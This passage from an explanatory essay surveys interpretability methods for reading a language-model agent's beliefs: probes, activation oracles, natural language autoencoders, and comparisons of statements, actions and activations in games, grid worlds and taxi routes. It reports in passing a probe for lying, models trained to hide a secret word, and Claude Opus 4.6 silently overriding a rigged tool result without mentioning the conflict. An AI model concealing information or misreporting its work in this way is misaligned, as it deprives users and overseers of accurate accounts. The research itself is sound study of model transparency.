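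| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for the Python version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the truth | The reading is 3.9 for projects whose files clearly name 3.9 |
| Coherence | Readings are logically consistent and survive rephrasing | "Production runs 3.9" and "production does not run 3.9" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | The method also works for databases and operating systems |
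| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Changing the representation changes the code |

They mainly have in mind a probe for truth in general. It would use the activations a model produces while reading a sentence to classify whether the model represents that sentence as true or false. A developer could then test any sentence without training a new classifier for it. But the model would have to read the sentence in a separate run, so the result would have the same timing problem as an elicited belief.

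Accuracy is required even when the developer is looking for a false assumption, because researchers have to start with cases where they can be fairly sure what the model takes to be true. Dennett's observer similarly begins by attributing true beliefs to a system. Once the probe works on the cases they are fairly sure about, researchers can apply it where the model may be wrong.

A probe can be accurate and still fail on coherence. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did very well at separating true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes therefore weren't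 simply detecting whether the model took a sentence to be true.

The underlying problem is that other properties coincide with truth in any usable set of examples. The statements have to be uncontroversial, so most of the true ones are also widely believed and easy to verify online. *Rift* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a probe for lying, trained on history questions, also separated lies from honest answers perfectly on geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to tell the prompts apart.

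The Python probe could fail in the same way. If most of the 3.9 projects in the training data are old, the probe may learn to detect old code, and the developer would mistake a sign of copied style for a sign of the version. The researcher would need 3.9 projects with modern code and 3.12 projects with old code to tell the two apart.

Evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others, because the direction that separates truth from falsehood differs between tasks. But in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements and applied to statements in a chat format ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time for one model and 99% for another. That probe might still track how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than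 what the model believes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. If so, the failures with negation may be weak evidence about other models.

A probe may also find a belief that isn't the agent's own. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model trained on text by many people has no single set of beliefs, and instead represents the beliefs of whichever people or characters the context suggests. If the developer has written "we're on 3.12 now", the activations may well represent the developer's belief that the version is 3.12. A probe trained on files that state the version might detect this and output 3.12, even if the agent is still coding for 3.9.

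### Information the model has but does not use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a variable, but not that the model uses it. For example, a configuration file in the context may leave traces of "3.9" in the activations at many later tokens without those traces affecting whether the model writes a match statement or a chain of tests.

Some of a probe's success may also come from its own training, because a classifier with thousands of weights and a modest number of examples can learn regularities that the language model never learned. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give each word the same arbitrary label wherever it occurs and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a high score means that the probe can memorise them. The original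 probe is informative only to the extent that it scores higher than the control probe. Even a probe that does so may have found information that the language model does not use.

Researchers have to change a model's activations to test whether the model uses the information in them. Andreas describes a language model trained on product reviews in which one number predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. When the researchers fixed that number at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example with an intermediate step. When Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a pattern associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that pattern with the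 one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

For the coding agent, the researcher could compute the average activation for 3.12 projects, subtract the average for 3.9 projects, and call the difference d. They would then add some multiple of it at the moment when the agent starts the handler:

h′ = h + αd

If the agent now writes a match statement, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the representation probably affected its choice. If it still writes the chain of tests, it may have been ignoring the version, or it may have had a second reason, such as matching the surrounding files. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. A model that represents a noun as singular should follow it with "is", but what an agent does with a belief depends on its goals and its other beliefs.

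Šekrst and Geld argue that an effect on the output shows that the altered state has a causal role, but that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or simply a tendency towards a certain output. Adding d might just make the agent favour modern syntax. The researcher could check whether the same change also makes the agent accept a library that needs Python 3.10 and stop running its tests under 3.9. It should do both if it altered the agent's assumption about the version, but neither if it only made the agent prefer match statements.

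### The differences nobody suspects

Even if all of this works, the developer can confirm that the agent was assuming Python 3.9 only because someone suspected the version and built a probe for it. In the original method, a program compares two files and finds the difference even if nobody had thought of it. A probe can't do this, because its builder has to choose the variable in advance. If the true reason was a note in the agent's memory that the team dislikes match statements, even an accurate probe for the Python version won't reveal it.

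A company could keep a few hundred probes for common sources of confusion, such as language versions, operating systems and testing rules. These would catch some surprises, but not those specific to one team. Even a perfect probe for truth would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to write the sentence to test.

This limitation matters more for reconciliation than for most uses of probes. A safety researcher who wants to detect lying knows what to look for, but a puzzled user often doesn't, and a user who did would need little explanation.

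### Asking questions of activations

Since 2025, researchers have made progress on decoders that describe activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and the researchers add the saved activations to the copy's own at the placeholders. They trained the copies on about a million examples of three tasks:

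- answering questions about the instructions that the original model had received;
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true;
- predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation came from.

A developer could ask such an oracle an open question, such as "What is the agent assuming about the server?"

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. They also trained models on invented biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles often guessed wrong, and because they weren't trained to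 express uncertainty, their answers didn't show when they were guessing.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways to tell an oracle's good answers from its bad ones. The four oracles tested named the secret word in 17% to 65% of cases. Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal, and one of the four reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Sampling the answer twenty times and counting how often the most common one came up worked much better. Giving the oracle the twenty possible words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them worked best, and more than doubled accuracy in some cases.

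This last method would suit the Python example, since there are only a few plausible versions to compare. But the developer would have to know that the question was about versions, so the method is more reliable but lacks the openness that made the oracle attractive. Accuracy can also depend on which layer the activations come from. One oracle was right in 41% of cases with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but in only 6% with activations from halfway, so failing to find an assumption at one layer is weak evidence that the agent isn't making it.

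### Descriptions without questions

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question altogether. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a few short passages of English about it. The second receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original:

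reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Nobody has to label what the activations mean. The copies are first trained on summaries written by another model, and a penalty keeps the text from drifting too far from that style, because nothing else in the reward requires readable English. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

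One case comes close to what reconciliation needs. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker writing in a second language. Users had no reason to suspect that the model understood the conversation differently than they did. This finding led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the question that would have revealed the misunderstanding.

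In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool for some arithmetic. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. A user would naturally assume that the answer came from the tool. The descriptions indicated that the model had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this.

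The second copy can also be used to edit the model's activations. The researchers took a description written while the model was composing a couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and converted both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time. One could similarly change "3.9" to "3.12" in a description of the coding agent's activations and see what code the agent writes. This would be the closest these tools come to editing a line in a planning file, though it would be less reliable, since a planner always follows the edited line.

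### How much the decoders invent

A description can be useful even when most of its details are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only the descriptions, another language model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic and sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy. Yet for each autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it.

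One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These invented names might still help the second copy reconstruct the activation, because the text was about someone's real name and the last two surnames resemble the right one. Šekrst and Geld object to the method because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it truthfully, and the training rewards only identification.

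Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes in the descriptions were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true, so they read the descriptions with this in mind. But reconciliation often depends on a detail. "The code targets an older version of Python" would be a helpful theme, but the developer needs to know whether the version is 3.9 or 3.11, because match statements work only in 3.11.

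It's not clear that better training will help. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the original study, but in three models that Lek and colleagues trained, it rose as reconstruction improved. Their variant of the training slowed the increase. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training the decoder to prefer accurate descriptions.

These error rates measure agreement with the source text, not with the model's internal state. If the agent assumed 3.9 and no file mentioned it, a correct description of that assumption would count as unsupported. The measure therefore can't distinguish an invented assumption from a real one that the agent never stated, which is the kind the developer is looking for.

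A decoder's answer may also come from its own training rather than from the agent's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that, on a common set of factual questions, a language model given only the original text did as well as decoders given the activations. They then trained a decoder on facts about imaginary people that the model under study had never learned. A faithful decoder should not have found these facts in that model's activations, but theirs gave the right answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Guessing could explain part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, a decoder asked which Python version the agent is assuming might name the version that its own training suggests for such a project.

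In the most relevant test for explanation, *Would this change your answer?* found that none of three tools, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, helped a language model predict how a change in the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One model, for example, misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The predictor had to judge whether such an edit would make a difference, either from the transcript alone or with one of the tools as well. The tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something, so they may be better suited to finding what a model was trained to hide than to predicting ordinary behaviour.

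The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. A developer who read about an old Python version and a chain of if-else tests in the same description would still have to work out whether the first was the reason for the second. Better reconstruction may not solve this, because *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that it doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour better.

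### Who can look

All these methods need access to the activations, so for now they are mostly useful to companies that examine their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 before its release, and to people who run models with downloadable weights. Anthropic has released autoencoders for several open models, and anyone can try them in a browser on Neuronpedia (2026).

A team that has fine-tuned an open model for its own code may not need a new decoder. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned copies, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. But in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders reused on twelve models with a secret word produced that word at only 14% to 27% of the token positions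 tested, so a developer should look at more than one token.

The computation required also limits how many activations anyone can read. The main stage of training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips. The finished system writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. An agent that has read a large codebase will exceed that, so the developer would have to pick a few moments, such as the start of the new handler. A probe takes far less computation and could run on every token, but it would track only the variable its builder chose.

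Most people who use a coding agent built on a closed model can't record or change its activations, because they only send text to a company's servers and get text back. The company could run a probe and report a 94% probability that the agent was assuming Python 3.9. But users would have to trust that report, and couldn't check whether the probe had learned to detect the assumed version or just old code.

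## Whether statements, behaviour and activations yield the same model

Suppose the developer asks the coding agent which Python version production runs, and it answers "3.12". A probe on its activations gives 3.9, and the agent also seems to have assumed 3.9 when it wrote the code. If all three had agreed, the developer could have used whichever was easiest to obtain, usually the agent's answer. Since they differ, the explanation depends on which one the developer trusts.

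The best evidence on how often this happens comes from games and a simulated street map. These are very different from software engineering, but researchers know the true state of the world in them and can check each reading against it.

### Hidden cards and secret words

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b) play games in which the players have to work out something hidden:

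- In a matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table shows how many points each combination earns. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds.
- In a simplified poker game, three players hold one card each from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card wins.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

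The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They applied probes to its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an action. In a separate run, they gave the model the same context and asked it directly about the hidden fact.

The probes were more accurate than the answers on four of five measures: the opponent's probability of playing A, the matrix game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own), an opponent's card in the poker game, and the identity of the uninformed player in The Chameleon. Some answers were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common value.

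The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the model's answers were more accurate than the readings of its activations. The researchers did not train a probe for the word, because predicting it directly would have needed a more complex one. Instead, they compared the activations with the model's representation of each candidate word. The exception is probably due to this cruder method rather than to a difference in what the model had worked out.

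Sobotka and colleagues checked whether the probes were solving the problems themselves by training the same kind of classifier directly on information in the prompt, such as past moves and payoffs. This classifier came close to the probe only in estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting moves. It did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two types of opponent the model faced, while the probe did well at both, so the language model must have done some of the computation.

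The comparison still favours the probes in one respect, because in the matrix games they were trained on the true answers from about 2,600 games, while the language model had no such training before it answered. The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's answers, which were mostly easier to predict than the hidden facts. The same activations therefore contain both a good estimate of the truth and the basis for a worse answer, and a developer who wants to read "the agent's belief" from them would have to decide which one to look for.

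### Actions that fit neither reading

The models' actions often matched neither the beliefs decoded by the probes nor the models' own answers. For each belief, Sobotka and colleagues worked out the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is right. Best responses to the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the matrix games. For Llama, they would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Acting on the models' own answers would also have raised their payoffs.

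The 95% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts any gain, however small. The payoffs were also random, so in about half of such games one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points depending on what the opponent does, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a player can choose B without any belief about the opponent. A model that chooses A in such a game has chosen badly, but it hasn't necessarily gone against a belief about the opponent.

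Part of the problem was that Llama was biased towards the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The bias remained when the prompt listed B first.

This habit of favouring the letter A would mislead anyone who inferred the model's beliefs from its behaviour. An observer who assumed that Llama acts sensibly would see it play A too often and wrongly conclude that it expects the opponent to do whatever makes A the better choice.

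Models can also act well when neither the probes nor the answers are accurate. In the task with two types of opponent, both were least accurate in the hardest version, which described the types only by their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in that version and Qwen3 86%, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and the payoffs, without working out the opponent's type. If so, the explanation "it took the opponent to be the first type" would be false even when the move fits it perfectly.

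The difference between probes and answers can also change during a game. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other plays it 63% of the time. After seeing an A, the ideal revision is to multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. In the early rounds, the decoded beliefs followed the ideal revisions much more closely than the answers did. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the decoded and the ideal revisions had fallen to less than half its initial value. A comparison made at the start of a long task may therefore not hold later.

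For models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers could not access activations, so they could only compare answers with actions. Both models could reason before answering, and their answers were more accurate in almost every test and mostly didn't favour a particular letter. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning first, also came close to acting on its own answers in the simplest games. Best responses to those answers would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Stated beliefs and actions thus seem to match better in newer models, but the match was weaker when games had three actions.

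### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues measure how far an action departs from an agent's beliefs and preferences. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a 9×9 grid drawn in text, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid and was told whether it held the key. It then wrote some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

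Probes estimated the agent's belief b(s), which gives a probability to each possible state s: where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. To estimate its preferences, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that best account for an agent's past choices. Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s. The expected value of an action is then

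EV(a) = Σ b(s) × V(s, a)

The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action the agent took:

gap = max EV(a′) − EV(a)

Suppose the coding agent in the Python example assigns an 80% probability to production running Python 3.9 and 20% to 3.12 (these values are invented).

| What the agent writes | Value if production runs 3.9 | Value if production runs 3.12 | Expected value |
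|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of tests | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Match statement | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The gap is zero if the agent writes the chain of tests and 6 − 2 = 4 if it writes a match statement. The match statement is the better choice only when the probability of 3.9 is below 40%, so the chain of tests leaves no gap whether the agent is certain of 3.9 or considers both versions equally likely. A gap of zero shows that the action is consistent with the measured belief, but many other beliefs would have justified the same action.

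In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues measured the gap once by forcing a move before the agent had written any reasoning, and again after it had reasoned as usual. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, meaning that the agent's moves became more consistent with its belief. The probes suggest that the belief itself became less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, and their accuracy on whether the agent held the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

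Some of this improvement may come from the way the gap is measured. When a belief is spread over many locations, the expected values of the four moves tend to even out, so no move can fall far short of the best. The researchers also estimated the agent's values separately before and after reasoning, so the two averages may not be on the same scale. These estimates were weak predictors of the agent's moves in new states, with an accuracy of 29.2% before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the estimates are wrong, even a sensible move can produce a gap.

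### Reporting a wall and walking into it

In three grid-world decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, the agent also acted against its own reports. It tried to move into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when they asked. Three cases can't show how common this is, and because the agent answered in a separate run, it might not have been using that information when it moved.

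The researchers also compared reports with probes in 15 states, asking whether each neighbouring cell was a wall. The reports were always right, while the probes were right between 73.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the agent had reasoned yet. This is the opposite of what Sobotka and colleagues found, even though both studies tested gpt-oss-20b.

The most likely reason is that the questions were of different kinds. The prompt shows where the walls are, so the agent can look them up when asked, but it has to infer an opponent's card from the betting. If that is right, a developer should trust a coding agent's answers about what its files contain more than its answers about things it had to infer. "Production runs 3.9" could be either kind of answer, depending on whether a file states the version.

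An agent may need to be asked several times to get a reliable answer, even about something visible. In 33 states chosen to study failures, Okcu and colleagues asked the agent whether the key was next to it in each direction. The agent's most likely answer was right 67.4% of the time, but the most common of ten sampled answers was right 97%.

Reports about the grid also did little to explain why the agent's preferred move changed. The researchers stopped the reasoning at many points and forced a move to see which one the agent favoured. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 46 decisions, they also asked six questions during the reasoning: whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, and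 at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

The agent may have revised a belief that nobody asked about, such as which route around a wall was shorter. But a user with only these six answers would rarely learn why the agent turned the wrong way.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

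If a stand-in captures what guides the agent, changing the stand-in should change what the agent does. Okcu and colleagues tried this with the reasoning text and with the activations.

For the text, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The agent mostly followed that reasoning. On average, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move the reasoning had originally led to, and 13% to 17% to the move the agent had originally made from the prompt.

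The researchers could often change the agent's move by adding one sentence to its reasoning, which said that it should double-check and that the correct move was its current second choice. The agent switched to that second choice every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

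Editing the activations over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar contrast. When they pushed a model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent, its choices in the matrix games moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss-20b's choices did so only about half the time. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, though it didn't reliably make them play better.

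These experiments don't show that the text is the agent's real model. The sentence added in the grid world named a move, so it worked more like an instruction than a correction to a belief about the grid. If someone inserted "the right choice here is a match statement" into the coding agent's reasoning, the agent might well write one without changing its assumption about the server. The text also acts through the activations, so some change to them must have the same effect as the sentence. Okcu and colleagues tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, and they had no edit known to work on this model to check their method against.

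### A wrong map or a wrong position

Editing activations can be very effective when researchers know what to change, as it was in a model trained on taxi routes. That model is also the clearest case in which behaviour and activations imply different world models.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained several small language models only on directions for journeys through Manhattan. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, north-west, east. The models were not given a map of the street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

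The researchers generated 6,400 routes from each model and used them to reconstruct the map its directions implied. Their algorithm followed each route turn by turn and added the real street wherever there was one. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm invented a street, choosing the one that let the route continue longest. Even the map from the model trained on random walks through the city, which did best on most of their tests, contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others.

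Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model's map of the city was incoherent. To test whether occasional errors could explain the result, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map they rebuilt from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map rebuilt from the model's routes. The model also did badly when different routes led to the same place. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, but the model allowed the same continuations for both only half the time.

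A probe could already read the taxi's current intersection from this model's activations 99% of the time, which hinted that the model might contain an accurate map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found such a map. They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern for that intersection. Using these patterns, they identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

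The model had also learned how the streets connect. When the researchers inserted one intersection's pattern and gave the model a turn, the correct next intersection's pattern grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The researchers tested whether the model uses the map by replacing the taxi's position in the activations with an intersection one turn away from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then gave the turn that leads to the destination from the new position, a turn it never gave without the edit.

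Beckmann and colleagues explain the impossible turns by showing that the model's representation of its position is sometimes unclear. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, because most of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. The pattern for the true position is usually by far the strongest, but it weakens late in a long ride if the destination is still far away. The patterns for other intersections can then influence the next turn. This is very rare in ordinary training rides but more common in the longer journeys used to rebuild the map.

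| Share of impossible turns | State of the model just before the turn |
|---|---|
| 29% | The true position was very weak, and an unrelated intersection was strongest |
| 25% | An intersection with a similar pattern was strongest |
| 24% | The true position was strongest, but other intersections still influenced the turn |
| 16% | A signal to end the ride early was active, and the position was unclear |
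| 6% | The model gave impossible turns almost no probability, but random sampling picked one |

When the researchers strengthened the true position throughout each ride, the share of rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This supports their explanation, but it may not be complete, since the score on the test with two routes to the same place rose only from 0.524 to 0.691. The model had correctly identified the shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes they inspected for that test, including the 94 that failed, so the errors seem to have come later, in the long continuations.

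The check with random errors could not rule out this explanation, because a model that has lost track of its position doesn't make errors at random. Many of its impossible turns would be correct at some other intersection. This may be why its routes produced a stranger map than the randomly altered routes did.

For a passenger who asks why the directions include a street that doesn't exist, it matters which account is right:

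| | The map is wrong | The position is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The model has a false street at this intersection | The model took the taxi to be somewhere else |
| What the passenger should expect | The same mistake whenever a route uses that street | Mistakes mostly late in long rides, in various places |
| How to correct it | Remove the street from the map | Tell the model where the taxi is |

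In a planning file, these would be separate entries, one about what an action does and one about the current state. Model reconciliation could handle either, but the rebuilt map indicated the wrong one. A coding agent could fail in the same way. It might correctly assume that production runs Python 3.9, but lose track of which server a file is for and use a match statement in production code. A developer who concluded that the agent believed production ran 3.12 would be correcting a belief that was already right.

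The rebuilt maps were misleading about only some of the models. For the two models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections from the activations. Both models still gave excellent directions on ordinary journeys, so a model can give good directions without a good map. Having a good map also doesn't guarantee good directions.

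Even here, the result depends on how one reads the activations. Vafa and colleagues' probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the probe figure counts positions along rides and the other counts intersections that meet a standard. Still, someone with only the probe results would have thought these models' maps were much better.

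### What counts as a belief in these studies

Some of these disagreements may come from the measurements rather than the agents. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe extracts just before the model acts, and they don't assume that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues combine three probes into one belief, and the map that Vafa and colleagues rebuilt depends on rules such as the maximum length of an invented street. Different choices could produce more or less agreement.

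Sobotka and colleagues reply that their main result holds whatever the decoded estimate is called, because the models contained information that would have supported better play. That is a good reply if the aim is to find out why agents play badly, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to know which information an agent used to choose a particular move.

None of these studies infers the agent's beliefs about the same facts from each of the three sources independently: statements, behaviour and activations. The taxi models can't answer questions in words. In the card games and the grid world, the researchers compared actions with beliefs they had already measured, rather than inferring a separate set of beliefs from the actions.

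The models are also small by current standards. The largest model whose activations were examined here has 70 billion parameters, and the taxi model has 1.5 billion and was trained only on directions. It's unclear whether the readings would agree better in a leading coding agent, which is more capable but has far more to keep track of in a codebase than there is in a 9×9 grid.

The toy worlds gave the researchers advantages that a codebase would not. They could train probes because they had a complete list of possible states and knew which one was true. They could tell that the taxi model was no longer tracking the taxi's location because they had the real map and could change the taxi's position in the model's activations.

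## Whether an agent's beliefs stay the same from one context to another

The Fetch robot's planning file stays the same until someone edits it, so an explanation based on it holds until then. A language-model agent works from its context, which changes with every file it opens and every message it receives. The coding agent might assume that production runs Python 3.9 while an old deployment file is in its context, then assume 3.12 an hour later when it is working from a newer file. A developer who had learned that the agent assumes 3.9 would be puzzled again, even though the explanation was true when they heard it.

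### Beliefs before and after a debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured such changes in three stages:

1. They asked a model a question with nothing else in its context.
2. They gave the model a task that filled its context with text.
3. They asked the same question again.

The study measured the model's stated belief and its behaviour at the first and third stages. The stated belief was the model's choice between two opposing statements, and in some tests also a rating from 0 to 100. The behaviour was an action that implied a stance, as judged by another language model. In the published example for a moral dilemma, the model only has to say what it would decide as a city official, which is close to another stated belief. In the example for a political question, the model uses tools to approve or deny applications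 at a border checkpoint. It denied an applicant whose documents were missing, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though the model may simply have been doing the job.

The second stage had four kinds of task. In debates, two models argued opposing sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a possibly harmful request. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's position over ten rounds. For reading, models received up to 80,000 words by writers such as Edmund Burke and Karl Marx, and for research they looked up the same works on the web. The questions after reading and research covered 51 political issues.

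| Model and task | Stated beliefs that changed | Behaviours that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion with facts and data | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

An agent's stated beliefs and its behaviour don't always change together. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour changed more often than its stated beliefs, while GPT-5's behaviour changed less often than its stated beliefs. In longer conversations, stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing. A developer who checked only the agent's answers could therefore miss a later change in its behaviour.

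These were moral, safety and political questions, and the researchers asked for dilemmas without an obviously correct answer. A model that changes its position on one of these after ten rounds of argument may be doing nothing wrong. The Python version on a server is a fact that anyone with access can look up, so we can infer little from the percentages about how often a coding agent would change its assumption about the version.

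### Changes that would have happened anyway

Some of the answers would have changed without any debate, because language models sample their output at random. If a model chooses the first of two statements with probability p, two independent answers to the same question will differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

This is 18% when p is 0.9 and never more than 50%. Resampling alone therefore can't account for the 72.7%, and it could produce something like 54.7% only if GPT-5 had been answering almost every question at random. It might explain Claude's 24.9%, since a model that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time would change 25.5% of its answers. Geng and colleagues' significance tests compare the shifts after reading and research with zero, which is too low a baseline because resampling alone can produce a shift.

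Other studies suggest how often a model's answers change by chance. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that three models gave the same answer to an identical moral prompt between 85.6% and 98.8% of the time. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5's repeated judgements about persuasion agreed at least 92.8% of the time, but the least stable model's figure was only 71%. So chance might typically change between 1% and 15% of answers, and nearly 30% for an erratic model. GPT-5's behaviour changed roughly 10% of the time after both reading and research, and much of that could be chance.

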